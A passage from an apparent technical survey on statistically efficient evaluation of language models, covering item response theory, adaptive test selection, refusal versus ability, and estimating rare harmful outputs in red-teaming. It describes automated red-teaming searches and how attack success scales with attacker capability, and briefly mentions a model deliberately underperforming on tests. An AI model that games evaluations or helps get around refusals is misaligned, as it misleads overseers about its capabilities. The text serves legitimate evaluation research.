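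Barlas and colleagues compared the new method with the standard one on four problems: linear regression, drug concentrations, a person's preferences between baskets of goods, and the positions of hidden objects. Each problem had a version with a correct model, one with outliers and one with the wrong noise distribution. The new method helped most with outliers. It did worse than the standard method on the drug problem when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly. The standard method also worked well on the hidden-object problem when only the noise distribution was slightly wrong.

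The loss that handled outliers best requires continuous outcomes, so it can't be used for pass-or-fail answers. That leaves the power version, which, with ω = 0.2, got worse as more data arrived in the misspecified drug problem. Nobody has a good rule for setting ω before collecting data.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a similar update from a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an opponent then picks the least informative reality within a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance of the assumed model. The best response is to raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. For α close to 1, the experimenter should choose the design with the highest

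expected information gain − ½(1 − α) × variance of the information gain

so the rule avoids designs that might teach a lot or might teach very little.

They tested this on a regression with more extreme noise than assumed and on an A/B test (a comparison of two options) with success rates that varied more than assumed. Standard posteriors were badly overconfident in both, and lowering α improved their calibration. With the best design for each α, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.106 for the standard method to 0.071 in the A/B test, but only from 0.257 to 0.247 in the regression.

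But a cautious rule can produce odd designs. In another A/B test with 100 subjects, the maximin rule with low α gave every subject the same option and relied on the prior for the other. Its average error was still slightly lower than that of the method of Barlas and colleagues, but the rule, like the trace criterion, can leave one quantity unmeasured.

Tempering the likelihood widens the posterior but would leave the estimate in the opening example almost as wrong as before. An evaluator who suspects that the whole bank has shifted can add the same unknown shift to every difficulty in the model. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.4, the posterior standard deviation of ability is 0.43 after 60 matched queries and never falls below 0.37, however many more are added. As with an uncertain cut score, the evaluator then knows that more queries from the same bank won't solve the problem.

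### Refusal and inability

A model completes a dangerous task only if it complies with the request and is able to do the task:

P(success) = P(comply) × P(success if it tries)

A 30% success rate fits a model that always complies and can do 30% of the tasks as well as it fits one that complies half the time and can do 60% of them. For queries with a = 1 and difficulty 1, these two models have abilities of 0.15 and 1.4, which are on opposite sides of the cut score.

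Write c for the probability of complying and s for the probability of success if the model tries. The Fisher information from one answer is the matrix

| | c | s |
|---|---|---|
| c | s²/D | cs/D |
| s | cs/D | c²/D |

with D = cs(1 − cs). Its determinant is zero, so it has no inverse, and adding more answers of the same kind only multiplies it by a constant. The answers reveal the product cs but not the two factors, so the Cramér-Rao bound without a prior is infinite for each of them. With a prior the bound is finite, but it hides how much of the apparent precision comes from the prior.

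Very easy tasks could reveal c, because a model that tries them will nearly always succeed. This works only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often, and refusals can depend heavily on the subject. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models simulate text environments, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 71% of coding items and 3% of items about games.

A standard two-ability response model doesn't fit this situation either, because it adds the abilities together, so a very high level of one can make up for a low level of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such abilities compensatory. Compliance and skill are non-compensatory, since an AI model that always refuses has a success rate of zero, however skilled it is at hacking.

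The remedy is to record each response as a refusal, a failed attempt or a success. The share of refusals then estimates c, and the attempts estimate ability. If the model refuses half of 60 queries, only the other 30 provide information about ability. Psychometricians treat skipped exam questions similarly. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* describes models with one hidden variable for ability and another for the tendency to respond. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) applies a two-stage response model to language models, with refusal as the first stage.

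Benchmarks currently follow different conventions:

- *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider, and leaves refused runs out of the pass rate.
- *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) keeps refused runs as failures in its scores for hacking challenges and reports the refusal rate alongside.
- *PentestEval* (2025) reruns refused tasks, which was easy because there were only six refusals in 648 runs.

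If a model refuses 41% of tasks and passes 90% of the rest, its success rate is 90% when refusals are excluded and 53% when they count as failures. At a = 1, the gap is about two units of ability. The higher figure is usually the relevant one for a capability threshold, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. It can still mislead if the model refuses mainly tasks it would fail, or mainly tasks it would pass.

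A model's stated reason for declining to answer may not be the real one. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose "Unknown" on some questions with two possible answers. Without that option, they answered about 66% of those questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models attributed nearly all of their abstentions to the questions being unanswerable.

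A model that deliberately underperforms is a harder case, because its answers alone may not show whether it failed on purpose or lacked the ability.

### Whether item parameters carry over

The bank's parameters come from testing earlier models, usually in English, so the evaluator has to assume that they still hold for a new model or a translated prompt. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this assumption for translation by giving about 100 language models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages and estimating the parameters separately for each language.

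Agreement between the 11 rankings was 0.54 for difficulty, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. For discrimination it was about 0.18, not far above the 0.09 that unrelated rankings would give on average. The correlation in difficulty also varied between languages and was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. Much of the instability came from items that became easier or harder in translation.

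Even so, model rankings were fairly reliable. The half of the maths problems with the most information under the two-parameter model ranked models held out from the fitting almost as the full set did, with a median correlation of 0.95. On a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, the median correlation was 0.83, compared with 1.00 when the selection used difficulty alone. A threshold decision needs more than a correct ranking because it depends on the absolute level of ability. An evaluator who translates a bank of queries should at least re-estimate their difficulties, and should not rely on the English discriminations to choose among them.

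Parameters can also differ between models from different developers. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench requests, counting safe replies as successes. They compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores and found 13 requests on which the two groups still behaved differently. When they matched the models on separate scores for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, only one such request remained.

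The single score probably combined different traits. For example, whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on what it memorised, while whether it refuses a dangerous request does not. However, with only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, real differences between the developers could have gone undetected, and the separate scores may have absorbed some of them.

Some items are faulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. They added an upper limit to each item's success curve and compared a fit in which sufficiently strong models match the key with one in which they never do. If the second fits better, the key is probably wrong. A separate language model judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. The errors came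 from mechanical labelling rules and older datasets, while other suspicious items had no single best answer.

Faulty items are especially harmful in adaptive tests of strong models. The two-parameter formula can only describe an item that strong models keep failing as very difficult or poorly discriminating. If the item is estimated to be difficult, the selection rule will give it to strong models, for which it is most misleading. If 6 of 60 queries matched to a model's ability are impossible to pass, the model's success rate falls from 50% to 45%, and with a = 1 its ability estimate is 0.2 too low.

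### Checking the response model

Choosing some queries at random, say one in five, is a useful safeguard. These queries show how the model does on the whole bank, including queries that the selection rule would never pick. They also help with recalibration, because adaptively chosen queries all lie close to a test-taker's level and this narrow range makes discriminations look too low, as *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) notes.

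In a single short test, the random queries can detect only large errors. Twelve random queries with a = 1 and average information of 0.2 estimate ability with a standard deviation of about 0.65, so a bias of 0.4 in the estimate from the other 48 would go unnoticed. If the evaluator pools the results of twenty models, the standard error of the comparison falls to about 0.16, and a bias of 0.4 that they all share becomes detectable.

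To see where the response model fails, the evaluator can plot the residuals against difficulty, topic and the date each query became public. If the tested model passes more hard queries and fails more easy ones than predicted, the discriminations are probably too high. If it does unexpectedly well only on old public queries, it may have seen them in training. Queries with answer keys known to be wrong can also help detect this. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

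Held-out prediction tests the response model as a whole. The evaluator hides some answers, fits the model to the rest and compares its predicted probabilities with the hidden answers. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench answers. The ordinary two-parameter model with one ability gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 63%. Using separate abilities for the three kinds of request raised this to 77%.

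Adding a guessing parameter raised the figure for the single-ability model to 72% but didn't improve the three-ability model, so the apparent guessing may reflect an ability that the single-ability model leaves out. After the copyright items were removed, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted slightly better, so those items were not the only source of the three-ability model's advantage.

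If the response model includes two abilities but the answers depend on only one, the information matrix can become singular, a problem that *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (2026) studies. So the evaluator should add an ability only if it improves held-out predictions. For a frontier model, it makes sense to hold out the strongest earlier models rather than random answers, to test whether parameters estimated on weaker models still work for stronger ones.

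None of these checks can detect an error that shifts every difficulty in the bank by the same amount, because a higher θ fits the answers equally well. Finding such a shift requires evidence from outside the bank, which the evaluator can get by writing new tasks, keeping them private, calibrating them on the same earlier models and comparing the new model's estimated ability on the two sets. If the estimate is 0.4 higher on the old bank, the new tasks are the safer basis for the decision. Reliably detecting that gap requires about 400 matched queries with a = 1 from each set.

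## Searching for rare failures

Everything so far has dealt with measuring ability. Red-teamers often have a different aim, which is to find the worst prompt or to show that harmful answers are very rare. For measuring ability, the best query is one that the model passes about half the time. The prompt that matters for safety may produce a harmful answer only once in thousands of tries. (In this section, a failure means a harmful answer, not an unsuccessful attempt at a task.)

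### What a clean record proves

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn query produces a failure. It could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, so the evaluator mainly needs its order of magnitude, and it makes sense to estimate the logarithm ln p. The slope of p with respect to ln p is p itself, so the Fisher information in one answer is

p² / (p(1 − p)) = p / (1 − p)

When failures are rare, the information per query is almost exactly p. At p = 0.001, each random query provides about 0.001 units of information. A standard deviation of 0.5 requires 4 units, or about 4,000 queries. Those queries would produce about four failures, and the estimate would still typically be off by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. At $48 per agent task, they would cost $192,000.

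Information-based selection can't help if every query in the bank is this unlikely to produce a failure, because an answer can't provide more information than its entropy, which is only 0.008 nats here.

Most short tests will find no failures at all. The chance that n independent random queries are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

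After 300 queries without a failure, the upper limit is therefore about 1%. This "rule of three" is standard in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 queries were about biology, the upper limit for biology is about 10%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to public safety benchmarks. A model with a true failure rate of 0.001 would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites the paper reviews has 2,100.

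In a Bayesian analysis, the result depends on the prior. Suppose the evaluator considers every order of magnitude between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million equally likely for the failure rate p, which puts a 25% chance on p being above 0.001. After 300 clean queries, that chance is still 12%. If the prior extends down to 1 in 100 million, the chance after the same queries is 7%. The evaluator can't tell from the answers which prior is better, because a model that fails once in 10,000 queries and one that fails once in a million will both nearly always pass 300.

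For agents that act in many steps, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a clean record bounds the risk of a whole campaign only if the evaluator also has a model of how much harm failures cause.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

An evaluator who wants to find failures should send the prompts most likely to cause them. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an early example of this approach, presents a method for finding as many failing prompts as possible within a fixed number of queries. The method also limits how much the prompts' wording overlaps, because a thousand near-copies of one failing prompt amount to a single finding.

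The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an untried prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks prompts by expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt should beat a reference value based on earlier results, after a penalty for repetition. A prompt that is certain to make the model fail can have a high expected improvement even though its expected information gain is zero.

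Lee and colleagues tested BlenderBot-3B, a 2020-era chatbot, with queries from a pool of a million machine-written prompts. In 20,000 queries, random choice produced about 160 failures (0.8%) and adaptive choice produced about 2,060 (10.3%).

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to current models and agents. One language model writes the tests, a second is the target, and a third judges the answers. After trying each of 12 risk categories once, the program mostly chooses the next category by Thompson sampling. For each category, it draws a random number from Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), where f is the number of failures in n tests so far, and it then tests the category with the highest draw. A separate rule makes the test-writing model vary things like language and format. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures, and 58 of the remaining 87 went to the two categories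 where the target was weakest.

The best test for finding a failure can differ from the best test for estimating the failure rate. Suppose a model has failed 30 of 100 tests in category A and none of 10 in category B, and the two categories are equally common in use. With uniform priors, the next test has a 30% chance of failing in A and 8% in B, so a search for failures should choose A. Thompson sampling would choose B only about 2% of the time. But a test in B should reduce the variance of the estimated overall failure rate about 23 times as much as a test in A, because the evaluator knows so little about B.

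The failure rate among prompts found by a search is therefore a poor guide to the rate in use, as Zhang and colleagues say of their own results. Running the test until the rate stabilizes does not solve this. In one set of runs against Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the average rate across seven judges changed by only 0.1 percentage points between 225 and 285 tests, but the individual judges' rates had levelled off at values from 28% to 77%, even though the target was the same.

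### When reweighting works

An evaluator can recover the rate in use if the selection probabilities are known. Write u(x) for the probability that prompt x comes up in use and s(x) for the probability that the evaluator selects it, and let y be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

estimated rate = average of y × u(x)/s(x) over the queries sent

This estimate is unbiased if s(x) is above zero for every prompt that could cause a failure in use. The selection probabilities can change as answers come in, as long as the evaluator records them at each step.

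Suppose that 1% of prompts in use belong to a risky group with a failure rate of 10%, and the rest fail once in 10,000 queries. The overall failure rate is 0.11%. An evaluator who sends 150 queries to each group will see a raw failure rate of about 5%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of use gives an estimate that is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for 300 random queries.

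Reweighting helps much less with an upper limit. The evaluator doesn't know that the second group is so safe, and 150 clean queries only show that its failure rate is below about 2%. Since that group makes up 99% of use, the limit on the overall rate is also about 2%, twice the limit after 300 clean random queries.

Neither search method allows this correction for all of its results. A rule that always sends the highest-scoring prompts gives all the others a selection probability of zero. In CART, the probability of each category could be calculated, but nobody knows how likely a user is to send the prompts that the test-writing model invents. Lee and colleagues do begin with a random batch, which gives a fair estimate for their pool, but not necessarily for real users' prompts.

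The selection probabilities are easier to obtain when the evaluator samples many answers to one prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew answers from a version of the tested model altered to give harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the altered one. The evaluator can compute both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every token it produces.

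The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would usually contain no failures. However, the comparison excluded prompts on which 10,000 direct samples had found no failure, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have.

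*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that reweighting beat random sampling on small models with artificial inputs. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the tested model, without altering it, and periodically shifts more of its sampling to partly written answers that look more likely to end in a failure.

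### Forecasting the worst prompt

A single run is a crude measure of how dangerous a prompt is. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Ordinary rewording could also change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that another wording is safe.

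Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each test prompt, they estimate p, here the probability that this particular prompt produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme-value theory, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types. If it is the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line as ψ increases. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to much larger numbers of prompts.

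For example, suppose the top 1% of test prompts have failure probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line through these two points, it shrinks by another third for every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Predicted failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
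| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |

*Illustrative extrapolation from the first two rows.*

A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly find no failure here, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3% on the average failure rate. The forecast gets more information from the same prompts because it uses a probability for each one, but unlike the rule of three, it assumes the line stays straight beyond the data.

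The main tests used four Anthropic models from 2024 or earlier and up to 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

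Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues criticise this approach and use their reweighted estimates instead. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, with good results. This was a much easier test, because the predicted set was little more than twice as large as the set used to predict it and contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

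The forecasts can also help an evaluator decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as prompt writers, assuming that Sonnet's prompts cost 10 to 100 times as much. The evaluator tries 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, forecasts the worst prompt each would produce with the remaining budget, and spends all of that budget on the more promising model.

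Across 223 combinations of budgets and costs, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, a modest improvement over the 54% from always picking the model that won more often. Most of the wrong choices were between models with fairly similar results. When the true results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This is plausible for ordinary users if the evaluator samples from real usage. It is much less plausible for attackers, who change their prompts when the first ones don't work.

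### The red-teamer's own capability

The failures a search finds also depend on the red-teaming model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of a red-teaming model with a target model. They measured success on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts each, and counted the best result from four automated methods. More capable red-teamers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the red-teamer.

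To measure capability, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of broad knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score to log-odds and defined the gap as the red-teamer's value minus the target's. Their median fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This is a two-parameter logistic curve, with the red-teamer's capability as the ability parameter and the target's as the difficulty parameter. For a target that scores 82% on the benchmark, the curve predicts a success rate of about 7% for a red-teamer that scores 62%, and 31% for one that matches the target. Reporting either figure as a property of the target alone would omit its dependence on the red-teamer's capability.

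The curve is only a rough guide. The median curve excludes four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their benchmark scores would predict, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also note that a weaker model specially trained for red-teaming might do better than its general capability suggests, and that their four methods don't cover everything a human might try.

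In the CART experiments, which used newer models, the failure rate also depended on which model wrote the tests. Seven models took turns writing tests for Kimi K2.6, and the average failure rate ranged from 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 57.8% with GPT-5.5. The choice of test writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The average was only 20.6% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the tests, so general capability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Each combination ran only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

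An evaluator should therefore report the red-teamer, the number of attempts and the budget along with the result. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 1% limit applies to that red team's attempts, and a stronger attacker may succeed much more often. When comparing two versions of a model, the evaluator should use the same red-teamer on both. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears, because attackers can use it too.

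## How much adaptive selection has saved on language models

Several large experiments with adaptive selection on language models report savings, often between 80% and 99% of a benchmark. Those figures compare a short test with the complete benchmark, so part of the saving comes from asking fewer questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and cites evidence that less than 20% of the questions in some widely used benchmarks can give results close to the full ones. Comparing adaptively chosen queries with randomly chosen ones shows what adaptive selection adds. By that measure, the savings range from about tenfold to none, and on one safety benchmark random choice did better.

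### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking, their version of Lord's rule, on six open models with up to 65 billion parameters. They evaluated 61 to 94 training checkpoints of each model on six general benchmarks. In one test, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures the same skill, and counted how many places the prediction was off.

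| Questions | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

*Average error in the predicted rank, in places.*

Ten adaptively chosen questions predicted rank slightly better than 100 random questions scored the same way. But with 100 questions, about three-quarters of the improvement over plain accuracy came from the scoring, which needs a calibrated question bank but not adaptive selection.

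Adaptive selection did more for stability. Hofmann and colleagues measured how much a model's score jumped between neighbouring saved versions, relative to its overall progress. With 100 questions, the ratio was 19.8 for plain accuracy, 17.8 for ability estimates from random questions and 6.1 for ability estimates from adaptively chosen questions. This matters when a model's score is near a threshold, because an unstable score can cross it by chance.

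The adaptive tests also avoided mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low estimated discrimination, so the selection rule rarely picks them. This is reassuring for models of this strength, but less so for frontier models, because a mislabelled question can look like a very difficult one.

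### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, each covering 29 to 82 models. They repeatedly set aside ten models, calibrated the questions on the others, and ranked the ten by their answers to a small selection of questions. They then measured the rank correlation between this ranking and the one from the full benchmark, which they call agreement.

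| Benchmark | Models | Questions in full | Questions used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, best random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

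*The number of questions used is the first at which adaptive selection reached 0.90. On SafetyBench it had not done so when the search stopped.*

The most striking result is on AIR-Bench, where six adaptively chosen questions replaced 5,694. Random choice needed at most 38 questions to reach the same agreement, so adaptive selection reduced the number needed by at most about sixfold. On HarmBench, random choice did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random choice reached an agreement of 0.90 with about 556 questions, and adaptive selection was ahead only in very short tests (with 19 questions, it reached about 0.71, against 0.46 for random choice).

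An agreement of 0.90 is also a fairly loose standard. If ten ranked models are split into five neighbouring pairs and the two models in each pair swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.94. Such a ranking is useful for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether a particular model falls above or below a cut score.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest predicting where adaptive selection will help by dividing the standard deviation of the fitted discriminations by their mean. A high ratio means that a few questions provide most of the information, so finding them should matter. If the questions are about equally informative, the ratio is low and a random choice should be enough.

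The rule fails on half the benchmarks. SimpleSafetyTests has the lowest value, 0.46, but one of the largest gains. HarmBench has a middling value, 0.61, and no gain. SafetyBench has the second-highest value, 0.93, but adaptive selection eventually fell far behind on it. Spagliardi and colleagues call the measure important but incomplete, and suggest that the benchmark's size and how much models generally agree also matter.

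Calibration error is another likely reason. With ten of the 29 SafetyBench models set aside, only 19 were left to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 questions. Some questions will look very discriminating by luck, which raises the spread, and the selection rule will tend to pick them. The scoring formula can't be the main problem, since random questions scored with the same formula reached 0.97. When a fixed subset of 68 questions chosen by Fisher information had to include questions from every quarter of the difficulty range, its agreement on SafetyBench rose from 0.68 to 0.84.

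### A production agent at Meta

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers keep changing the model, prompts and tools, and they check each version on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. The study used 574 of these runs from 52 days, with the 287 runs from the first 28 days for calibration and the other 287 for testing. The methods therefore had to predict later versions from earlier ones, as they would in real use.

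| Questions | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

*Average error in the estimated pass rate of the complete run, in percentage points.*

With 100 questions, adaptive testing that modeled ability as a single number was no better in practice than random sampling, and with 75 or fewer it was worse. It used the Rasch model, which assumes that all questions have equal discrimination, so it picked questions that the agent should pass about half the time. It then used the answers to predict the other results. If the questions of middling difficulty mostly test one skill, the predictions will be wrong for the other questions.

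The version with several abilities chose questions by D-optimality and had the lowest error at every test length. It also allowed discriminations to vary, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra abilities. Interpolating between rows of the full results gives an estimate of about 180 randomly sampled questions to match 100 adaptive ones, and about 330 to match 200. Good adaptive selection therefore saved roughly 40% of the questions.

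The errors are distances from the score on the complete run, which is itself an uncertain measure of the agent's ability. If the pass rate is between 50% and 80%, a score from 519 independent questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. A short test that comes within one point of the full score may therefore be more than one point from the agent's pass rate on new questions of the same kind.

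She and Lin also tried reusing old results. They filled in the usual result for any question that had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous week, and ran only the rest. This ranked versions well but estimated their scores poorly. When they ran 69% of the questions, the error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for random sampling with about as many questions.

### Why Meta chose fixed subsets

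Although adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate method, the team deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. To build a subset of 200, the team sorts all the questions by estimated difficulty, divides them into 200 groups of about equal size, and takes the middle question from each. Every version of the agent gets the same questions.

The main reasons were practical. Meta's evaluation system runs questions in parallel, but an adaptive test asks them one at a time. If each question took five minutes, 200 adaptive questions would take almost 17 hours, far longer than the complete parallel run. With a fixed subset, developers also know the workload in advance and can see exactly which questions a new version has started to fail, whereas two versions given an adaptive test may have few questions in common.

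The fixed subsets also needed little calibration. A subset of 200 questions built from 14 runs on a single day had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as the 1.40 for one built from all 287. She and Lin applied the same subsets to 299 runs of five other families of agents. With 200 questions, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling, though the advantage varied between families. The method only has to put questions in roughly the right order of difficulty, which is much easier than estimating their discriminations.

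She and Lin suggest that the 14 runs may have been enough because the agent was mature and changed little from day to day. They recommend recalibrating the bank after material changes to the model, prompts, tools or execution system, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also recommend running the full benchmark from time to time and comparing its pass rate with the estimate from the subset, which can show when old item parameters no longer fit.

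Fixed subsets did nearly as well as adaptive selection in some of the other experiments. Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 80–92% for their best fixed method and 80–95% for adaptive selection on the safety benchmarks where both reached an agreement of 0.90, apart from HarmBench and AIR-Bench. On AIR-Bench, the fixed method saved 99.8% and adaptive selection saved 99.9%. In the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, an existing fixed subset called metabench predicted ranks with an error of 8.7 places, against 8.6 for an adaptive test of the same length. But metabench's scores jumped more than three times as much between neighbouring versions of a model.

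Adaptive tests are also harder to train for, which matters in red-teaming, though a company testing its own product can ignore this advantage. A developer who knows the questions on a fixed test can train a model to do well on them or to refuse them. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, which presents an adaptive system called ATLAS, two models' tests shared only 11–23% of their questions on average. The evaluator can get some of the same protection by drawing a new fixed subset for each model, but then can't compare models directly question by question.

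### Predicting performance on other tasks

Most of these experiments measure how well a short test reproduces results on the rest of the same benchmark. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, studied the harder problem of predicting results on different tasks. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks, and used a new model's answers on some tasks to predict its accuracy on 112 others.

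The response model includes a general ability and a few narrower ones. The method picks each new question because it is expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the predictions for the target tasks, a criterion known as V-optimality. The average error was below seven percentage points after 16 questions and below six after 128. Asking eight times as many questions reduced the error by only about one point, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from differences between tasks rather than from too few answers.

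Krumdick and colleagues also accounted for the cost of each question. For GPT-4o, an average question about errors in tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Dividing each question's score by its expected number of tokens cut the tokens needed for a seven-point error from 141,000 to 22,000, compared with almost 400,000 for random selection. Simply picking the cheapest questions did not work.

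Although the target tasks were new to the tested model, the method relied on 55 other models' answers to them, so it can't predict success on a newly written hacking task that no model has tried. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, because their cost depends heavily on settings such as the limit on reasoning length. Frontier evaluations now deal mostly with reasoning models, and only a preliminary analysis suggested that the results also apply to them.

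### Tests that stop at a target precision

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive test of medical knowledge that 38 models answered live. The models first answered a private bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions, then took the adaptive test separately, which stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The questions did not need to be calibrated on language models because more than 40,000 medical students had already answered them.

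The adaptive tests used 37 questions on average and took about eight minutes instead of almost seven hours. Their ability estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with those from the full bank. In simulations with a similar stopping rule, adaptive selection needed 58 questions and random selection needed 89. Random selection would already save 96.8% of the questions in the bank, and adaptive selection raises this to 97.9%. For an evaluator, the useful figure is the 35% saving over random selection.

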